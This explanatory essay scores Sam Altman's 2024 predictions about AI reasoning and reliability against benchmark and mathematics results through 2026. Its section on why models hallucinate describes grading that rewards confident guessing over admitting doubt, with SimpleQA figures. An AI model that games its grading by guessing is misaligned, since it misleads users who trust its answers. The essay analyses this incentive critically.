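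Some trends also change direction. The GPT-4 report discusses a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better, so anyone who had extended the trend would have wrongly predicted a decline.

Amodei told Patel that the average loss was "super predictable" but that specific abilities were very hard to predict, much as one can know the average weather but not the weather on a particular day. He also said he had been wrong about most things when he reasoned from theory. In 2020, for example, he had wondered whether it was already time to put as much effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, as into predicting text, but simply making the models larger kept working for longer than he expected.

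Scaling laws therefore gave Altman good reason to expect better models, but they were of limited help in predicting the items on his list. They were most useful for reasoning, and even there OpenAI's predictions assumed that it would train the larger model in the same way as the smaller ones, so a new training method could make the predictions unreliable. By the 2026 interview, Amodei was describing a similar pattern for reinforcement learning, in which scores on mathematics contests rose by about the same amount each time a company multiplied the length of training by a given factor. But Altman could not use such a curve to predict whether OpenAI would connect ChatGPT to a user's calendar, because that depended mainly on the company's own decisions.

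### Forecast, product plan and sales message

A forecast is a judgement about what will happen. A product plan sets out what a company intends to build, and the company may change it. A sales message is meant to persuade people to buy a product, invest in the company or work there, and it can succeed even if its prediction turns out to be wrong.

After saying that people wanted different styles and assumptions, Altman added, "We'll make all that possible." He was predicting that these options would exist and announcing that his company would build them. He was also giving dissatisfied ChatGPT users a reason to keep paying, by promising a version that would suit them better. This sales motive does not make the forecast false, but it gave Altman a reason to mention the improvements he expected and leave out the ones he doubted.

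Some of the improvements were already on sale, so a listener in January 2024 could have mistaken a description of existing products for a prediction. In the interview Altman said that OpenAI had launched images and audio in ChatGPT. The company had also introduced GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users could customise, which The Decoder connected with the personalisation item. Tom's Guide noted that Microsoft and Google had begun to link their assistants to people's documents and email.

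A correct prediction deserves less credit when the forecaster controls the outcome. If OpenAI adds a calendar connection after its chief executive said it would, this mostly shows that the company carried out its plan. Better reasoning and reliability depend on whether research succeeds, which no executive can decide, so correct predictions about them are stronger evidence of foresight. However, Altman gave no threshold for either.

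### The list as questions for January 2026

Altman's list named particular abilities, so a Slashdot reader's complaint that he and Gates "didn't really say anything at all" is too harsh. But nobody can score the list without adding the missing details. The questions below all use 11 January 2026 as the deadline. Altman gave no thresholds, so the numbers in the strict versions are only examples.

| Item | Lenient version | Strict version |
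|---|---|---|
| Speech, images and video | Can a paying user talk with ChatGPT aloud and make images and short videos with OpenAI's products? | Has OpenAI released a single model that both accepts and produces speech, images and video? |
| Reasoning | Has a released OpenAI model beaten GPT-4's score on a named mathematics test? | Has a released OpenAI model solved 80% of the problems in a named contest held after its training, with one attempt at each and an outside tester? |
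| Best of 10,000 answers | On a named set of questions, is a new model's first answer right as often as the best of 10,000 from GPT-4? | On the same questions, is its first answer right as often as the best of 10,000 of its own? |
| Styles and assumptions | Can users give ChatGPT lasting instructions about style? | In 100 long test conversations, do outside raters find that at least 95% of replies follow the user's chosen style and assumptions? |
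| A person's own data | Can ChatGPT read a user's email and calendar with permission? | Using both, does it book at least 95 of 100 test appointments as the user would have wanted, without correction? |

The result for the first item can depend on how the question is worded. By January 2026 people could talk with ChatGPT and use it to make images, and OpenAI offered video generation through Sora, a separate model, so the lenient question resolves "yes". The strict one resolves "no" because OpenAI had not released a single model that did everything on the list. Tom's Guide had described the next model as fully multimodal, with video support, which is close to the strict version. But Altman had said "eventually video", so he may not have meant that video would arrive within two years. It would also be fair to ask only about speech and images, and that question would resolve "yes".

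The reliability item is harder to turn into a question, partly because Altman's figure can't be literal. GPT-4 answered most MMLU questions correctly without 10,000 attempts at each. He was presumably talking about requests whose answers vary in quality, such as requests for an essay or a difficult piece of code. If each attempt independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being very good, there is about a 63% chance that at least one in 10,000 will be. Majority voting, which had helped Minerva on MATH, would not find that answer, because the best answer would also be one of the rarest. The system would have to recognise good answers or produce them much more often.

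The two versions in the table also set different targets. The lenient target is GPT-4's best of 10,000 attempts, and the strict target is the new model's own best of 10,000. For example, if GPT-4 solved 80% of a set of problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, and a new model solved 85% on its first attempt and 99% at least once in 10,000, the lenient question would resolve "yes" and the strict one "no". The strict target usually rises as the model improves. The questions must also have open-ended answers, because a program guessing at random on a multiple-choice test would almost certainly pick the right option at least once in 10,000 attempts.

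On the last two items, the answer to a lenient question can be yes before the forecast begins. GPTs already let users customise ChatGPT in January 2024. If the question about personal data covered any company's assistant, the links that Microsoft and Google had started to build might have settled it on the day Gates released the interview. The strict versions test whether the features work well, which is a much better measure of progress. But Altman never promised a 95% success rate, and a system that booked 94 of 100 appointments correctly would fail even though most users would probably call it a success.

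Anyone who marks the list after the deadline can therefore decide the result by choosing the lenient or strict version of each prediction. If every lenient version came true and every strict version failed, a supporter could report five successes out of five and a critic none. In 2026 Amodei complained to Patel of a similar confusion over his own prediction that AI would write 90% of the lines of code. He said people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers.

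The fairest question matches what the speaker said and had an uncertain answer at the time. If informed people would have given "yes" a 98% chance in January 2024, we learn almost nothing about Altman's judgement when the question resolves "yes". The lenient reasoning question is too easy because it requires only that a new model beat an old one on a single test. The strict version's answer was uncertain, but the question writer, not Altman, chose the 80% threshold, so a failure would not show that Altman was wrong.

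## How the reasoning milestone turned out

On 12 September 2024, eight months after the Gates episode, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. o1 differs from GPT-4 in how OpenAI trains it and in how much computation it uses for each answer. Most later progress on reasoning tests builds on these two changes.

### From GPT-4 to o1

GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting the next word fragment in a very large body of text. OpenAI then trained it further to give answers that human raters preferred. Chain-of-thought prompting could improve its answers, but little in its training rewarded reasoning steps for leading to a correct result.

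OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning on its own chains of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the method only in outline. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in detail, in *DeepSeek-R1*. It works roughly like this:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a numerical result or a piece of code that must pass certain tests.
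2. It writes several attempts, each with a long chain of steps before the final answer.
3. The program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody marks the steps.
4. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Then the process repeats with other problems.

DeepSeek subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves sometimes. It also suits mathematics and programming much better than essay writing, where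 no program can reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

DeepSeek first tried this on a model that it had given no worked examples of long reasoning. The model's solutions grew longer, and it began to go back and correct its own mistakes. Its score on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The extra computation per answer comes from the length of the chain, because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word fragment. A chain of 10,000 fragments therefore takes about 100 times as much computation as a chain of 100. OpenAI found that o1's AIME accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. The charts use a logarithmic scale for computation, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation rather than adding a fixed amount.

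OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, a newer relative of GPT-4. These are its figures for a single attempt at each problem:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% |

Elsewhere in the same post, GPT-4o's AIME score is 12%. The gain was largest on problems that need many dependent steps and small on MMLU, a knowledge test already close to saturation. Human raters strongly preferred the early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

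More attempts raised the scores further. o1 scored 83% on AIME by majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem. OpenAI also trained a version for programming contests and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Limited to 50 submissions per problem, as contestants are, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the human contestants. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, which would have won gold, so the model could write much better programs than it could select from its own attempts.

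### FrontierMath

By then MATH could no longer separate the leading models, so attention moved to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the benchmark. Tiers 1 to 3 date from late 2024, and Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems, followed in July 2025.

| Date | Tiers and version | Best score |
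|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Tiers 1–3, original | 2.0% |
| December 2024 | Tiers 1–3, original | 24% (OpenAI's claim for o3) |
| End of 2025 | Tiers 1–3, original | 40.7% |
| July 2025 | Tier 4, original 50 problems | about 5% |
| September 2026 | Tier 4, corrected 43 problems | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Epoch AI gives the figures for Tiers 1 to 3 in its review of forecasts for 2025. The 24% for o3, the successor to o1, came from OpenAI's own test of an unreleased model, and OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 released in April 2025, it scored only about 10%. Scores for models that people could use therefore rose more steeply during 2025 than the table shows.

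The two Tier 4 scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct solution is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so the old scores may be too low. If 42% of the problems in each tier were faulty and no model could score on those, 5% on the original Tier 4 would mean about 9% on the sound problems. The corrections therefore explain very little of the rise to 97.6%. On the same assumptions, the 40.7% on Tiers 1 to 3 would become 70%. That is an upper limit, since many errors were probably less serious, but it makes the end-of-2025 figure an unreliable baseline for any trend.

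QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, later solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Todd gives a FrontierMath score of 94% by September 2026, but he does not say which tiers or version it covers, so it cannot be added to either series.

### ARC-AGI and two scores on one day

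The ARC-AGI tests measure something less dependent on schooling. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of its games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified these scores:

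| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | o3 | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

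Each new version of ARC-AGI brought scores back to nearly zero, and each time they recovered faster. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 took almost a year to rise from 3% to 85%, while those on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to at least 63% in under six months.

ARC Prize published both Astra scores on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use OpenAI's features for managing its context, the material it can draw on at any moment. This matters in a long game because a model that loses track of what it has tried will repeat its mistakes.

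Suppose someone had predicted a score of at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by 31 December 2026 without naming a harness. On 3 September the prediction came true with the adapter but fell 27 points short on the Standard harness, where it would still be open. A forecaster who had given it a 20% chance would have a Brier score of 0.64 if the adapter counts. If only the Standard harness counts and no model reaches 90% on it by the deadline, the Brier score would be 0.04.

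The right harness depends on what the forecaster wanted to know. Someone asking what customers can do with OpenAI's technology has good reason to include its context features. The Standard score is fairer for comparing models, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like figure. OpenAI used the score that favours it when it announced that Astra "saturates" the test.

### OpenAI's mathematics claims of 2026

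During 2026 OpenAI began to report solutions to previously unsolved problems, unlike benchmark problems, whose answers are already known. In May an unreleased model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known claim about distances between points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed that summer.

On 8 September the company announced a much larger result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that it can, and comes with a written proof and a version in Lean that a computer can check.

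According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 AI agents first spent about 50 hours on a problem related to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI then set roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes itself for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to translate the result into Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing for the solution cost $6 million to $10 million.

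The Lean code compiled, and mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct but found its 166 pages almost unreadable. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from it. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and by late October Todd expected formal validation could take several years.

Two disputes affect what the result shows about the model. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, were working on a closely related problem, and Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew about their approach. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. If the agents did have a hint, they had less to discover. The other dispute is over whether OpenAI solved the real problem. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, explains that OpenAI's proof left open the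 case in which no outside force pushes the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts a breakdown with or without such a force, but many mathematicians regard the unforced case as the real problem. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed to have solved that case. In the following week they had still not released a numerical calculation that their proof depends on.

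#### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro, far less than the Navier–Stokes run. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat this as unverified until they can try the model themselves.

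*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release four days later. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 (9%). It claimed full solutions to 63% of those, or about 6% of the problems posed. Most of the results were general proofs, and only about a fifth were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by searching through cases.

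One of the largest results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing part of that region. The proof has a Lean version, but OpenAI did not produce it by its standard three-hour procedure. In another manuscript, OpenAI claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

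On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the other two depended on a construction that the error had invalidated. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

About 42% of the main results have a complete Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same share at the end of November, so formal checking seems to have made little progress since then. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Human checking is slower still. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and thought seven were relevant. Only one of these had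 a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

The Lean software confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the real problem. By 10 October, nobody had done this for the OpenAI release as a whole.

A result from Anthropic has since passed that test. On 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long in Lean, which he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI's 7/8 result for the zeta function is weaker and follows from this proof. The proof also largely settles the AI Impacts question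 about long-standing problems "such as a Millennium Prize problem", unless a proof doesn't count when a mathematician chose the approach. Alpöge did choose it, though he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him.

### The dispute over what counts as reasoning

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale, from chatbots to systems that can do the work of an organisation. The second level, "Reasoners", meant systems that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools. OpenAI placed itself at the first level, close to the second. After o1 came out, Altman said it had reached the second level.

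The definition combines an easy condition, that the problems be "basic", with a hard one, that the system solve them as well as a person with a doctorate. OpenAI reported that o1 had beaten experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, but added that this did not make it more capable than such a person in every respect. o1 therefore met the standard on a test of difficult exam questions. Whether it did so for problem-solving in general was open to argument, and OpenAI set no test to settle this.

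#### Apple's puzzles

The best-known challenge came in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

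Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, both kinds failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The Apple group concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

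Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed the models' failures to the tests. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the Apple group had counted failure to solve them as errors. In the Tower of Hanoi, a full list of moves for a large stack would not fit within the models' output limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote one. Lawsen, who had listed Claude as a co-author, later said he had meant the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

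His complaint about the river crossings is correct, but the one about length explains only some of the failures. If a move takes ten word fragments to write down, a limit of 64,000 fragments leaves room for about 6,400 moves, which is enough for the 4,095 that 12 discs need. Eight discs need only 255 moves, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, pointed out in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025) that Claude solved seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never solved eight.

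Accumulated mistakes do not fully explain that drop either. If a model completes 127 moves without a mistake 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it should complete 255 moves about 64% of the time. Its success rate instead fell to almost nothing, which suggests that the model changed its approach, perhaps by giving up on writing out every move. The shorter chains of thought fit this explanation. A person might do the same, but one who knew the algorithm and had enough paper could carry on.

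#### What later results add

The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that these models only repeat solutions from their training data. Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. Long proofs also consist of the kind of dependent steps on which the models failed in Apple's puzzles, and they are far longer than 255 moves.

However, the Apple group tested models working alone. A model that uses Lean can make thousands of mistakes and still finish with a correct proof, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow. Lawsen asked for a program, which also let a computer carry out the moves. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to test. A model with a proof checker can now prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century, but the same model might not carry out a simple procedure correctly every time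 without the checker. OpenAI's sign error is a small example of what can happen when a proof is released without that check.

Skill in mathematics may also not carry over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are some evidence against this, since those games have little to do with school mathematics, but games also give clear feedback on success.

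Outsiders have trouble studying the reasoning. OpenAI shows users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, and it published summaries for ten of the 372 October results. For most of the others, mathematicians can judge the proof but not how the model found it or how much it borrowed from existing work.

### The verdict on Altman's prediction

The lenient question was whether a released OpenAI model had beaten GPT-4 on a named mathematics test. If the test is MATH, the answer was "yes" by May 2024, four months before o1 and without a reasoning model. In *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 76.6% and the original GPT-4 scored 42.5%. OpenAI's later comparison with o1 gave GPT-4o 60.3%, which is still higher than GPT-4's score. The answer was therefore "yes" in January 2026 and still is in December 2026.

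The strict question required a model to score 80% in a contest held after its training, with one attempt at each problem and an outside tester. The answer in January 2026 depends on the contest. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, ran OpenAI's o3-mini on the AIME of February 2025, a few days after the model's release. It solved about 87% of the problems, averaged over four runs (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). If the AIME is the named contest, the strict question also resolves "yes", eleven months before the deadline.

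A month later, the same group found a very different result on the US Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, not just the numerical answers used in the AIME. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave o3-mini less than 5% of the marks. OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, but with a model it had not released. If the strict question named either of these olympiads, the answer was still "no" at the deadline.

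The contrast between the two dates is clearest on research-level problems. At the end of 2025 the best score on FrontierMath's easier tiers was 40.7%, about half of the 80% threshold. By September 2026 a model OpenAI was selling had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. FrontierMath is not a contest, so these scores do not settle the strict question as worded, but it is harder than the AIME.

Altman himself said only that reasoning would improve, and it had done so well before January 2026. He was also right to suggest that reasoning might matter most. It is less certain how much foresight this took. In November 2023, around the time he spoke to Gates, Reuters reported that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, which had shown some success on school-level mathematics. Reuters later reported that Q* had become Strawberry, the project that produced o1. When Altman made the prediction, he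 probably knew that his own researchers had already begun to improve reasoning.

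## How the reliability milestone turned out

Altman's complaint about GPT-4's reliability was that it could produce a good answer to most questions but could not do so every time. The word "reliability" covers at least four properties, and AI systems have improved on them at very different rates. Suppose an airline uses an AI agent to handle refund requests:

- Average accuracy is the share of requests that the agent handles correctly.
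- Consistency is how often the agent reaches the same result when it receives the same request again.
- Knowing when it is wrong means that the agent reports low confidence in the cases it gets wrong, so that staff can check them.
- Staying within instructions means that the agent does only what the airline permits, for example by confirming a customer's identity before it pays a refund.

An agent that rejects every request is perfectly consistent but often wrong. One that handles 95% of requests correctly can still be dangerous if it gives no warning about the other 5%, or if some of its mistakes are unauthorised payments.

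### The best of 10,000 answers

Altman wanted the best of 10,000 answers every time. If a single attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being good, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including a good answer, as calculated earlier. In that sense, GPT-4 could already produce the answer Altman wanted but couldn't select it from the others.

Selecting a good answer is hard because there are so many bad ones. If a checker accepts every good answer and only 1% of bad ones, then given 10,000 answers of which one is good, it will accept about 100 bad answers along with the good one. A user who picks one of the accepted answers at random will get the good one about 1% of the time. To raise that to 50%, the checker could accept only about one bad answer in 10,000.

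Lean, a proof checker, comes close to reliably picking out correct mathematical proofs, which helps explain why mathematics advanced so quickly. Most requests have no such checker. Poor selection among candidate solutions also limited o1's score at the informatics olympiad.

A developer can also use reinforcement learning to make good answers more common, so that selection matters less.

### Any success or every success

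Researchers use two measures to separate what a system can do at least once from what it does every time. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

A system that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding in all eight.

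Over a whole benchmark, the two measures also depend on how failures are spread across tasks. For example, two hypothetical agents could have the same accuracy even though Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

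Agent A is more useful when someone can check its answers and run it again. Agent B is safer to run unattended, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to people. When a developer reports the best of many attempts, the result is close to pass@*k*, but a customer who runs an agent unattended every day needs a high pass^*k*.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, relates an agent's success to the length of the task. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the method:

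1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

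The curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Tasks must therefore be about one-eleventh as long for the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%.

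A longer 50% horizon does not guarantee a longer 80% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, much shorter than Claude's, but its 80% horizon of 32 minutes was slightly longer. METR's margins of error are wide, so the two models may be equal at 80%.

On Claude's logistic curve, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds of success, from 1:1 to 4:1, and divides the task length by 10.7. If the curve is extended, each further fourfold increase in the odds divides the task length by 10.7 again.

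| Success rate | Odds of success | Task length on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 min |
| 94% | 16 to 1 | 2.5 min |
| 98.5% | 64 to 1 | 14 seconds |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7 seconds |

The last three rows are calculated from the formula, not measured. METR chose a logistic curve because it fits the results reasonably well overall, but it may not have the right shape near 100%. Faulty tasks also matter much more at that level, since even a perfect agent can't reach 99% if 2% of the tasks are marked incorrectly. Telling a true success rate of 99% from one of 97% would take several hundred attempts at tasks of about the same length, and METR's original set had only about 170 tasks of all lengths.

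A time horizon is also a poor measure of consistency. Claude could reach an 80% success rate on half-hour tasks by succeeding four times in five on each task, like Agent A, or by always succeeding on four-fifths of the tasks and always failing the rest, like Agent B.

### The prediction that hallucinations would end

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, wrote on Twitter that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Altman told an audience in India the same month that the problem would be much smaller in a year and a half or two years. Others thought the problem was permanent. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*, quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who said "This isn't fixable" and argued that the technology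 did not suit its proposed uses.

Suleyman's deadline could be the first or the last day of 2025, and "largely" could mean almost anything above half. His prediction clearly failed if the deadline was the earlier date. In April 2025 OpenAI reported results on PersonQA, its test of facts about public figures. The hallucination rate was 16% for the reasoning model o1, 33% for its successor o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini, although both newer models were better than o1 at mathematics.

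The later date is more favourable to him. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it measured how many answers contained at least one major factual error, using requests typical of ChatGPT and letting the models search the web. The rate was 20.6% for GPT-4o and 22% for o3, but 4.8% for GPT-5 when it reasoned before answering and 11.6% when it did not. The improvement with reasoning is large, though these are OpenAI's figures for its own product. Even then, few people would say that a fault found in about one answer in 20 had been largely eliminated.

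Models continued to make many more mistakes without web search than with it. The newsletter writer Karo Zieminski reports that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions that a model does not answer correctly, this rate is the share that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. The rate can therefore be high even if the model gets most questions right. A model that answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, answers 34 wrongly and declines to answer six has a hallucination rate of 34 out of 40, or 85%.

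Altman's own assessment had become more modest by September 2025, when he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that models used to hallucinate all the time and "now hallucinate a little bit", according to Cockatoo's transcript. In early November 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* put the chance at 8%. "Fixed" is a stricter standard than Suleyman's, and the market's creator was to judge it without a numerical threshold. By February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* put the chance at 40%.

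### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that training produces some false statements and that the usual way of grading models then encourages them to keep guessing.

The first part of the argument is that writing only true statements is at least as hard as recognising whether a statement is true, because a model that could do the first could also be used to do the second. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that would help a model recognise the truth. If a birthday appears only once in the training data, the model has little chance of learning it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the researchers expect a model that has completed only this first stage of training to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

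The second part concerns incentives. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer therefore expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting doubt, so guessing always pays. OpenAI illustrated this with two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
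|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose scoring existing benchmarks differently, by telling the model how sure it must be to answer and taking away points for mistakes. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For *t* = 75% the penalty is 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, and does better to decline and score 0. Like the Brier score for forecasters, the rule gives the best expected score for being honest about doubt. With a penalty of one point per mistake, o4-mini would score −51 out of 100 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4, both lower than the 0 they would have scored by declining every question.

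The argument about incentives is convincing, but it puts a lot of the blame on public benchmarks. OpenAI decides how to reward its own models during training and does not have to wait for others to change their tests. The SimpleQA figures suggest that it had already begun to reward restraint by the summer of 2025.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two other explanations. One is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can favour agreement over accuracy. The other is a mathematical proof that no language model can be right about every possible input. This proof does not refute Suleyman's forecast, because he did not predict perfection and a model can avoid a false statement by declining to answer. The paper also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are right.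 If so, there is often some sign within a model that it is about to make a mistake, and developers could train it to use that sign.

### Princeton's tests of AI agents

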